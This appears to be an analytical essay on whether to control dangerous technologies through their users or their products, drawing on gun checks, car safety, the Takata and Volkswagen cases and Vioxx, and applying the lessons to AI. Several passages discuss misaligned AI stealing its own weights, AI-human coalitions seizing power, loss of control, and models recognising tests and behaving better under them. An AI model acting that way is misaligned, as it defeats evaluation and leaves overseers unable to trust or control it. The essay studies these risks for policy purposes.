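# When the user is the victim of a harmful technology and not its source

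## Rules that treat the user as the danger

User-directed controls are rules that limit the harm from a dangerous technology by acting on the people who use it. A government can license users, check their backgrounds, require training, monitor what they do or punish them afterwards. Guns, explosives, aircraft and bank accounts are all subject to such controls, and AI developers have begun to adopt them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, which includes limiting access to a dangerous model to vetted groups of users.

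Product-directed controls, such as design standards, recalls and liability for defects, apply to the product or its maker rather than the user. Most dangerous products are subject to some user-directed and some product-directed controls, and the right balance depends on where the harm comes from. Screening customers, for example, does not fix a defect in the product. The source of harm is easy to identify for a stick of dynamite. It is harder to identify for an AI system that can mislead its user, or for a misaligned one, which pursues aims that neither the user nor the developer intended.

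### Licences, background checks, training and vetting

A background check searches records of a would-be user's past conduct and screens out anyone with a disqualifying entry. Buyers at licensed gun dealers in the United States go through one. *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025) reports about 22.4 million applications for firearm transfers and permits that year. Agencies denied about 371,000 of them, or 1.7%. Among denials with a stated reason, 46% were for a felony conviction, indictment, charge or arrest, while drug use, mental health commitments and domestic violence convictions each accounted for 6 or 7%. The checks use past conduct as a proxy for future intent, which nobody can observe. The proxy is crude, but the checks seem to do some good. RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) describes mounting evidence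 that dealer checks reduce homicides. RAND (2026), drawing on 207 studies, reported more confidence than before that laws requiring a permit to purchase may also reduce homicides.

A licence excludes some people and sets lasting conditions for the rest, who risk losing it if they break them. Since 2003 anyone in the United States who wants to receive or transport explosives has needed a federal licence or permit. As the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives explained to the trade (ATF, 2003), the law bars felons, fugitives and drug users, among others, from possessing explosives at all. Managers must submit fingerprints and photographs. The bureau also checks the blasters, warehousemen and drivers who handle explosives, which earlier law did not require. An occasional buyer can get a limited permit for $25, which allows six purchases a year within one state. Inspectors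 generally visit licence holders at least once every three years to check how they store explosives.

Training requirements address the danger that well-meaning users will crash. *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience*, a US federal regulation in the eCFR, requires applicants to be private pilots of single-engine aeroplanes to complete at least 40 hours of flight time, whatever their motives. This includes 20 hours with an instructor and 10 alone. They must do some of the flying at night, including ten take-offs and landings, and spend three hours flying by instruments only.

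Vetting means checking who someone is, and whether they can be trusted, before giving them access. The gun check is one example, and banks also vet every new customer. eCFR's *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks* makes banks collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, verify the customer's identity, and check the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists. The stated purpose is to fight terrorist funding and money laundering. Under guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, identity checks alone do not meet a bank's obligations, because banks must also report suspicious activity. These duties are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and some people now want to extend them to AI. The rules probably deter a few of the criminals they fail to screen out, since a customer with a verified name is easier to find.

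These controls assume that harm comes from the user, who either intends it or lacks the skill to avoid it, and that the product adds no danger of its own. A buyer's clean criminal record is no evidence that a rifle's safety catch works, and a pilot's 40 hours of flight time are no evidence that the plane's wings are sound. For guns and dynamite, the assumption is accurate enough that few people notice it.

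### Source, victim and unwitting intermediary

A user can be the source of the harm, its victim, or an unwitting intermediary whose account, device or labour harms others.

AI users have been both sources and victims of harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes how state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used ChatGPT for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up access. The user was the victim in November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, an incident that *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example.

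Hoffmann also describes a case in which the users were intermediaries, the staff of the testing company ETS. ETS ran voice recognition software over recordings of an English test taken by immigrants to the United Kingdom, to catch people who had sent someone else to take it. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS declared a result invalid only if two employees agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. A background check on the reviewers would presumably have found nothing. One can still blame them a little, because a 97% cheating rate should have alarmed them.

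After an accident, a user harmed by a technology can easily be mistaken for the source of the harm. US road safety investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system had passed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. A regulator who assumes that drivers cause crashes may well record these as driver error.

Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The user alone intends the harm in only one of them, misuse. In "harm by design" the developer intends it too, as with apps that produce fake nude images. Another mechanism is attack by outsiders. The other three are unintentional: the AI fails, the humans overseeing it fail, or a working system does damage because it is used in the wrong setting. AI failure is the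 most prominent of the six in the database. Because the database depends on journalists, its proportions don't match those in the world, but Hoffmann suspects that it over-represents misuse relative to duller mechanisms.

Many victims are not users. Allmendinger and colleagues, who compiled 9,001 AI incidents recorded since 2016, cite earlier research in which the harm often fell on third parties, groups or society. A control that checks only users can also miss harm that reaches these people through an honest user.

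### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Writers on AI safety usually sort disasters by who wanted the outcome. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives the common definitions. A disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if it happened through error and nobody in power wanted it. Controls on users address misuse and accidents caused by unskilled users.

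Grace then argues that the categories are less helpful than they seem when applied to specific scenarios. In her example, Bob runs a struggling business and can buy an AI system that will make it thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as companies run petrol vehicles while believing in climate change. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses successful. This looks like misalignment, because the strange values behind it were the AI's. It also looks like misuse, because people like Bob chose it knowingly, and for the legislators who left the choice to Bob it may have been an accident. The outcome needed both Bob and the AI, and Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than an odd corner case.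 A background check would not flag Bob as a dangerous user.

Shah and colleagues accept that real cases mix misuse and misalignment. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. They keep the distinction because the countermeasures differ. In misuse, "the user is an adversary", and they propose keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary, and they propose monitoring it and limiting its access, as a company would with an employee it cannot trust.

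The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* proposes dropping the distinction between people misusing AI and AI causing harm unprompted. Once AI systems act on their own, misusing one amounts to giving it an order, and what follows looks much the same as if it had acted unprompted. Monitoring for one threat therefore largely works for the other. The talk instead uses the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge within them. This argument is persuasive for monitoring but not for vetting, because vetting can affect only the first step, when a person does or does not give the order.

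Krueger (2023) objects to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is existential risk, such as human extinction), arguing that it excuses the people who build and deploy a technology whose dangers they should have foreseen. Steven Byrnes replied that people are blamed for accidents all the time, and that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes seems right about ordinary English, but Krueger's worry still has some force in regulation, where unintended harms can easily end up with nobody required to fix them.

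### Where each control acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide where to place controls without settling what each party wanted. It divides the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact, and society can intervene before any of these five steps. In the paper's example, a developer builds a general-purpose model (development), which then becomes available (diffusion). A cybercriminal uses it to write phishing messages to an arms manufacturer's staff (use) and gets into the company's files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die (impact).

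Background checks, bank identity checks and licence refusals act just before diffusion, when someone decides who may have the product and on what terms. The threat of losing a licence acts later, just before use, by discouraging harmful use. Bernardi and colleagues put punishment at the same point because, although the penalty follows the crime, the threat of it deters people beforehand. Pilot training fits best between use and initial harm, because it makes a crash less likely once the flight goes ahead. A bank's report of suspicious activity often comes later still, when the money has moved and the aim is to limit what follows. Design standards belong at development, before there are any users to vet.

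Bernardi and colleagues say in a footnote that "operation" would be a more general term than "use", because after some losses of control over an AI there need not be a "user". Without a user, a regulator cannot prevent harm by refusing or withdrawing a user's licence. In their example of lost control, companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no longer oversee what it decides. No individual intends harm. The responses they list are limits on automation in high-stakes fields, human approval of certain decisions, audits, and the removal of harmful AI systems from decision-making roles. All of these restrict what the system may do, whoever deployed it.

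### How much harm vetting can remove

A simple model shows what is at stake in the balance. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out careless users, whom a further term could represent and training could improve. Total harm H is

H = N[p·m + (1 − p)·d]

where N is the number of users, p the share who are malicious, m the harm that each malicious user does, and d the harm that the product does through each honest user, whether to that user or to someone else. Vetting lowers p and nothing else.

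Suppose there are a million users, one in a thousand is malicious (p = 0.001), and each malicious user does 100 units of harm. Together, the malicious users do 100,000 units of harm. Perfect vetting reduces p to zero, and an honest customer replaces each malicious user it turns away.

| Harm through each honest user (d) | Total harm without vetting | Total harm with perfect vetting | Share removed |
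|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 109,990 | 10,000 | about 91% |
| 0.1 | 199,900 | 100,000 | about 50% |
| 1 | 1,099,000 | 1,000,000 | about 9% |

Vetting prevents almost the same amount of harm in the top row as in the bottom one, roughly 99,000 units or slightly more. It also turns away the same thousand people in both, so an agency that judged itself by its denials would see no difference between a product that is nearly harmless to honest users and one that does ten times as much damage through them as all the criminals do. The break-even point is d ≈ 0.1. With one malicious user in a thousand, vetting removes more than half the harm only if a malicious user does about a thousand times as much damage as the product does through an honest one. That condition may well hold for a technology that could help one person start a pandemic.

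The model treats m and d as independent, but for AI they may not be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques, which developers use to try to make a system do what people want, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think some approaches could in principle avoid this. A system that follows instructions more reliably is safer for honest users but also more useful to criminals. If such a technique cut d from 1 to 0.01 and doubled m to 200, total harm would fall from about 1.1 million units to about 210,000, and perfect vetting would then remove some 95% of the rest. On these numbers, vetting helps most when honest people can already use the product safely.

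## How car safety moved from the driver to the vehicle

For the first half of the 20th century, most efforts to prevent road deaths concentrated on the driver. *Road manslaughter* explains that people at the time thought drivers lacked knowledge and skill, so governments educated them and gradually introduced training, tests and licences. According to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021), a history from the Federal Highway Administration, the US car industry supported better roads and more skilful drivers for decades while it made cars bigger, more powerful and faster. Safety campaigners often called the driver the "nut behind the wheel". Ford advertised a car on its safety features in 1956, but the model sold badly and the industry stopped using safety to sell cars.

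William Haddon, a physician with a background in public health, studied crashes much as a doctor would study an epidemic. *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (Haddon, 2021), a reissue of a 1968 paper, divides the problem into what happens before, during and after a crash. The Haddon matrix crosses these three phases with three places to intervene: the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. In the version in *A life course approach to injury prevention*, driver skill appears in only one of the nine cells, in the pre-crash phase. Good brakes are in the same phase, while seat belts and airbags are in the crash phase, when skill no longer helps much. A regulator using the matrix can accept that a driver caused a crash and still decide that the best remedy is a better steering column.

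In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of selling inherently dangerous cars, and singled out the Chevrolet Corvair for its tendency to swerve out of control and roll over. He told a Senate subcommittee the following February that even drunk or inattentive drivers, and the people they might hit, deserved a second line of defence, a car built to protect people in a crash. He argued for "remedial engineering rather than reprimand", citing government research which found that most accidents involved ordinary, responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability.

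According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, the big car makers at first responded by blaming driver error and poor roads. General Motors also paid private detectives to look for damaging information about Nader. When this became public, its head, James Roche, had to apologise on national television, and the book became a bestseller. The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 317 to 0. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) records that Robert Lutz, a car executive who disliked both Nader and the book, conceded 50 years later that government did have a role in car safety.

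President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. Time reported that the government had until the end of January 1967 to write safety standards, which carmakers would have to meet starting with their 1968 models. Johnson chose Haddon to run the new safety agency, the forerunner of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress also continued its efforts to improve driving, and a second act, signed the same day, paid for state road safety programmes.

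### Deaths per mile and lives saved

In 1921, about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The rate was 5.5 in 1966 and 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10, a fifth of the 1966 rate.

The rate fell faster before the Act than after it, by about 3.2% a year in the 45 years before 1966 and about 2.6% a year in the 58 years after, although it had begun to rise just before the Act, from 4.92 in 1961. Roads, medicine and the average age of drivers were changing throughout, so the trend alone doesn't show how much the Act or safer cars contributed to the fall.

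In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, combined the results of 82 evaluations the agency had published of individual standards and safety features. These evaluations typically compared deaths in cars built just before and just after a model gained a feature. His worked example starts with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes between vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point seat belts, if the drivers wore them, would cut the remainder by 42%, to 510. Front airbags would cut that by 25.3%, to 381.

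The actual estimate does the same calculation in reverse, starting from the number of deaths. For every 381 belted drivers who die in such crashes in modern cars, another 619 would have died without the three features. Applied to national crash records, this method gives an estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. By 2012, vehicle technology had cut the risk of death per mile by 56%, and all other factors had cut it by 57%. Together, these reductions left the risk at about 19% of its 1960 level (0.44 × 0.43).

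These figures include safety features that carmakers installed voluntarily or before the rules required them, so the Act was not responsible for all of them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drive less carefully. If he was right, any extra crashes would be included in Kahane's figure for "everything else" and not counted against the technology. Correcting for this could shrink the result, but I would be surprised if it overturned it.

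The number of lives saved by vehicle technology rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, the biggest jump in the series, mainly because states had begun to require people to wear seat belts. Many of those belts had been in cars for years, unused. In 2012, belts accounted for 15,485 of the 27,621 lives saved, more than all the other technologies combined. Energy-absorbing steering columns, which work without any action by the driver, saved 2,407. Seat belts save lives only when makers install them and people wear them, so neither group deserves all the credit.

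### How a recall works

Design standards apply to cars before they go on sale. For defects that appear later, the 1966 Act relies on recalls. Makers begin most recalls voluntarily, after finding a fault in their own tests and inspections. Others begin with complaints from owners, which NHTSA collects much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a guide for owners, explains that staff weigh the number and severity of complaints against how many of the vehicles exist and how long they have been on the road. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. If staff open one, they obtain the maker's data on crashes and warranty claims, and generally finish within 12 months. If the agency finds a safety defect and the maker refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall. The maker can challenge the order in court, where the agency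 has to prove its case.

A maker has five working days to report a defect to NHTSA after determining that it affects safety. Carter's *FMVSR Interpretation* (1971), a letter from the agency, records that the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15. The deadline does little about makers that are slow to make that determination. Partly for that reason, makers must also send NHTSA regular early-warning data and report their safety recalls in foreign countries, as NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* describes.

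The maker must then write to the registered owners by first-class post within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, even if no repair is available yet. It pays for the remedy, which can be a repair, a replacement or a refund. Many owners never take up the offer, and NHTSA has no power to make them. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87% for cars up to three years old, because their owners still go to the dealer for servicing. Older cars change hands, and their owners stop going to the dealer. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a recall repair.

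### Takata's airbags and the owner's address

The recall of airbags made by the Japanese company Takata is the largest in American history. Even in a minor crash, a defective inflator can explode and fire metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of February 2026 counts more than 67 million recalled airbags in the United States, 28 deaths and at least 400 reported injuries.

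Repairs began slowly. By November 2014, Honda and Toyota had each fixed fewer than 6% of their recalled cars, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014), and Takata warned that a wider recall would worsen a parts shortage. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016) reported that automakers had replaced about 18% of the inflators due for recall. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) shows that by January 2021 they had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of 67 million inflators, a total that includes those in scrapped cars. Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026) cites data from CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories, showing that more than 5 million vehicles still have the defective airbags.

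Recall letters don't always persuade the owners who receive them. Some owners told interviewers that they thought the airbag might simply fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would keep them safe. Research for the recall found that words such as "kill" and "explode" got more people to act than "defective" did. Stronger warnings may also help. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers whose owners had been told not to drive them rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018. A few owners seem impossible to reach. Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) describes a fatal crash in Kentucky in a 2002 Accord that Honda had recalled in 2011. Honda had tried more than 300 times to contact the car's owner.

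Makers get the names and addresses they need to write to owners mostly from state vehicle registration. Registration is a rule for users and does not fix inflators, but without it makers would often not know where the inflators were. The records go out of date quickly. Among unrepaired vehicles in older recalls, up to 30% change owner or address each year, and when one pilot project sent people to knock on doors, it found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong. Letters from state motor vehicle offices led to repair rates two or three times those from the makers' letters alone.

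Child car seats have no register of owners, so the maker of a faulty seat can notify only its distributors and the purchasers it knows about, as NHTSA explains. Recall completion rates are lower for seats than for cars, though the missing register is probably only part of the reason. Owners may also think a cheap seat is less worth the trouble of a repair.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

A recall also depends on somebody noticing the defect, and Volkswagen deliberately hid one. American regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide, a lung irritant, a car may emit, and they checked this mainly by running cars on rollers in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The software let the emission controls work fully during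 a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The company sold roughly half a million of these cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

The Volkswagen owners did not know that their cars harmed other people's lungs each time they drove to work, because neither the dashboard nor routine emissions inspections showed it. Vetting customers would not have helped, and might have made things slightly worse, since Volkswagen advertised the cars as clean and conscientious buyers may have been especially keen on them.

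Researchers outside the official testing system exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University, who used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. The same two Volkswagens passed when tested in a laboratory run by California's air regulator.

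After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. When it later pleaded guilty, it also admitted that an update to cars already on the road had made the software better at recognising tests. A recall can therefore make a product worse if the maker is dishonest and nobody checks the repair.

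The emissions test failed because the cars could recognise it. Some AI models can also tell when developers are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device deliberately, but a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, in which case no engineer would be guilty of cheating. The closest equivalent to the on-road measurements of the Jetta is for people whom the developer does not pay to measure how a model behaves in ordinary use.

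### Recalling software and AI

Car regulators already treat bad software as a defect. NHTSA tells owners that a maker must recall and fix a vehicle that poses an unreasonable risk, whether the fault is mechanical, electrical or "governed by software". In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the repair over the internet, so owners did not have to visit a dealer. This solves much of the problem that the Takata recall ran into, but it does not guarantee a good repair. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 after more crashes in updated cars, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could reverse it.

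Liability gives makers a financial reason to find defects early. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. That should help people harmed by an AI system, who can rarely examine it themselves. The maker can also be liable for a defect it introduces in an update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

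The directive has gaps that matter for AI. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who loses their savings by following a chatbot's bad advice would have to bring a claim under another law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

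Whether anyone can recall an AI model depends mostly on where it runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can replace it for everyone at once, with a completion rate close to 100% and no need for recall letters. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, within days. But a developer can also deliver a defect to every user overnight, whereas faulty cars reach drivers only as fast as they are built. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. A user who received dangerous medical advice last week still needs a warning, and the developer can send one only if it knows who the user is. Customer records kept for vetting could help here, as registration records do for cars.

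Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer again, and can copy it, modify it or pass it on under another name. The developer can take down the original, publish a warning and offer a better version, but it cannot disable the copies. The car-seat maker has a similar problem, because it can reach only distributors and known purchasers. Some developers ask people to register before they download, but a person who gets the file from a friend will not be on the list. Defective cars eventually rust or go to the scrapyard, which has helped to shrink the Takata problem. A model file does not wear out, although users may abandon an old model when a better one appears.

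## How Vioxx harmed patients who could not tell

Vioxx was the brand name of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold from May 1999 to September 2004, mainly for arthritis. It raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Over 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). A patient who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx could not tell whether the drug had caused it.

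Older painkillers of the same family, such as naproxen, block both forms of an enzyme called cyclooxygenase. Blocking the first form can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. Vioxx blocked only the second, COX-2, which made it easier on the stomach. But blocking COX-2 can also raise blood pressure, and it reduces prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots.

Patients could get Vioxx only with a prescription from a licensed doctor, who was supposed to judge whether the drug suited them. The trials still found harm among people who took it exactly as instructed.

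### What the trials found

Merck ran the VIGOR trial to find out whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen. According to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of Vioxx once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and gut injuries, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

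VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. The investigators favoured the second explanation. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a third at best. But with only 24 heart attacks, the true rate on rofecoxib could have been anywhere from about 1.7 to 20 times the rate on naproxen.

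The paper that announced the results in November 2000 left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the journal that published it, reported in *Expression of Concern* (2005) that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The omission lowered the overall ratio only from 5 to 4.25. It mattered more for patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, among whom the count fell from 12 against 4 to 9 against 4, and it led the authors to conclude, misleadingly, that the risk differed between these patients and those who had such a reason.

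The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, made the full count public in 2001. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the agency to ask for more safety trials, but it did not. In April 2002, information about heart risks was added to the drug's label. David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, later told a Senate committee that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

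The trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, called APPROVe, was meant to show that the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Researchers randomly gave 2,586 patients either 25 mg of rofecoxib (Vioxx) a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use, or an identical placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 46 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or similar clotting event, against 26 on placebo. That is 1.50 events a year for every 100 patients on rofecoxib, against 0.78 on placebo. The trial stopped about two months early, on 30 September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug the same day.

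The APPROVe researchers screened their patients more strictly than most doctors would. They excluded people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, a heart attack in the past year or a stroke in the past two years. They also required everyone to take at least 80% of their tablets during a six-week trial period on placebo. Vioxx still nearly doubled the rate of clotting events. In APPROVe, the relative risk looked much higher in people with diseased arteries, though the numbers were too small to be sure. Doctors might have done some good by keeping the drug from such patients. But in British records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clear increase in risk only in people with no history of heart disease.

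Bresalier and colleagues also reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which would have reassured anyone who had taken Vioxx for a few weeks. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed patients for longer and counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change much over time, and the data were consistent with an early rise in risk that lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug.

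### Why doctors noticed thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. In his testimony, Graham estimated that it caused birth defects in 5,000 to 10,000 children between 1957 and 1961. Many had shortened or missing limbs, a condition so rare that most doctors never see a case. A doctor who saw several in a year knew something was wrong and could ask the mothers what they had taken. William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany separately warned about the drug in 1961, and it soon came off the market.

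Heart attacks are common, so a few more of them attract no attention. At the rates in APPROVe, a doctor with 50 such patients would see a clotting event about every two and a half years if they took placebo and about every 16 months if they took rofecoxib. Few doctors would notice the difference, and those who did would probably put it down to chance.

A trial can estimate how many extra events a drug caused, but it can't show which ones they were. At the placebo rate, the rofecoxib group would have had about 24 clotting events. It had 46, so about 22 were extra. Each of the 46 patients could have blamed age, smoking or bad luck, and that explanation would have been correct for roughly half of them.

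Graham told the senators that he had worried about Vioxx because millions of people would take it and heart attacks were already common. Even a small increase in risk could therefore seriously harm tens of thousands of people.

### The dispute over the number of victims

Graham and colleagues tried to count the victims in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated* (2005). They searched the records of 1.4 million people who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers, held by Kaiser Permanente, a health provider in California, and found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, meaning a heart attack that led to hospital treatment or a sudden cardiac death. They matched each case with up to four similar patients who had had neither, and compared which drugs the two groups had taken. The odds of serious heart disease were about 1.6 times as high on rofecoxib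 as on celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug.

Their national estimate used a separate calculation:

extra cases = person-years of use × normal rate × (relative risk − 1)

A drug that doubles a normal rate of 7.9 cases per 1,000 people a year will cause 7,900 extra cases if a million people take it for a year. Graham and colleagues used the same method to estimate that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They took relative risks from Merck's own trials, 5 for the high dose and 2 for the standard dose, and combined them with normal rates of 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 and sales of 106.7 million American prescriptions.

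An earlier FDA memo, based on the Kaiser study, had put the figure for 1999 to 2003 at 27,785 (KFF Health News, *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*). Graham considered that far too low. Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, called Graham's higher estimates "junk science" (KFF Health News, *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*). Eric Topol, a cardiologist and long-standing critic of COX-2 drugs, told HealthDay (2005) that Graham's estimates were reasonable and even conservative.

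Galson's description was unfair, since the method is standard. But the range of 88,000 to 140,000 accounts only for uncertainty about the normal rate of heart disease, not about the relative risks, and the relative risk of 5 came from the 24 heart attacks in VIGOR. The true number was probably in the tens of thousands at least, but the evidence does not allow much more precision.

Graham also blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about its risks, and he argued that its officials were reluctant to admit they had approved a dangerous drug. He testified that senior managers at a meeting about Vioxx eight days before the withdrawal saw no safety problem to deal with.

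### How to find harm that patients don't notice

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale. It is necessary because trials before approval usually include only a few thousand patients, too few to reveal every danger.

If each patient has a probability p of suffering a particular side effect, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a trial of n patients produces no cases, researchers can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 cases among ten million users.

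The same calculation applies to an AI system that gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations. Up to one conversation in 1,000 could still be dangerous, and this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. It doesn't hold if the system behaves better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

The rule of three does not work for heart attacks, because in any large trial some patients will have one anyway. Researchers have to compare two rates, p₁ without the drug and p₂ with it. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

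n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

patients. At APPROVe's yearly rates of 0.78% and 1.50%, this comes to about 3,400 patients in each group for a year, close to the 3,059 and 3,327 patient-years that APPROVe actually recorded. If the drug raised the risk by only 18%, each group would need about 67,000.

Regulators therefore also collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and drug companies. One way to search these reports is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug and in reports about all others. In this invented example, each cell gives a number of reports:

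| | Heart attack | Any other side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The ratio is [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)], which here is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. Analysts commonly investigate a ratio of 2 or more if it is based on at least three reports. The ratio does not measure risk, because the database does not record how many people took the drug without problems.

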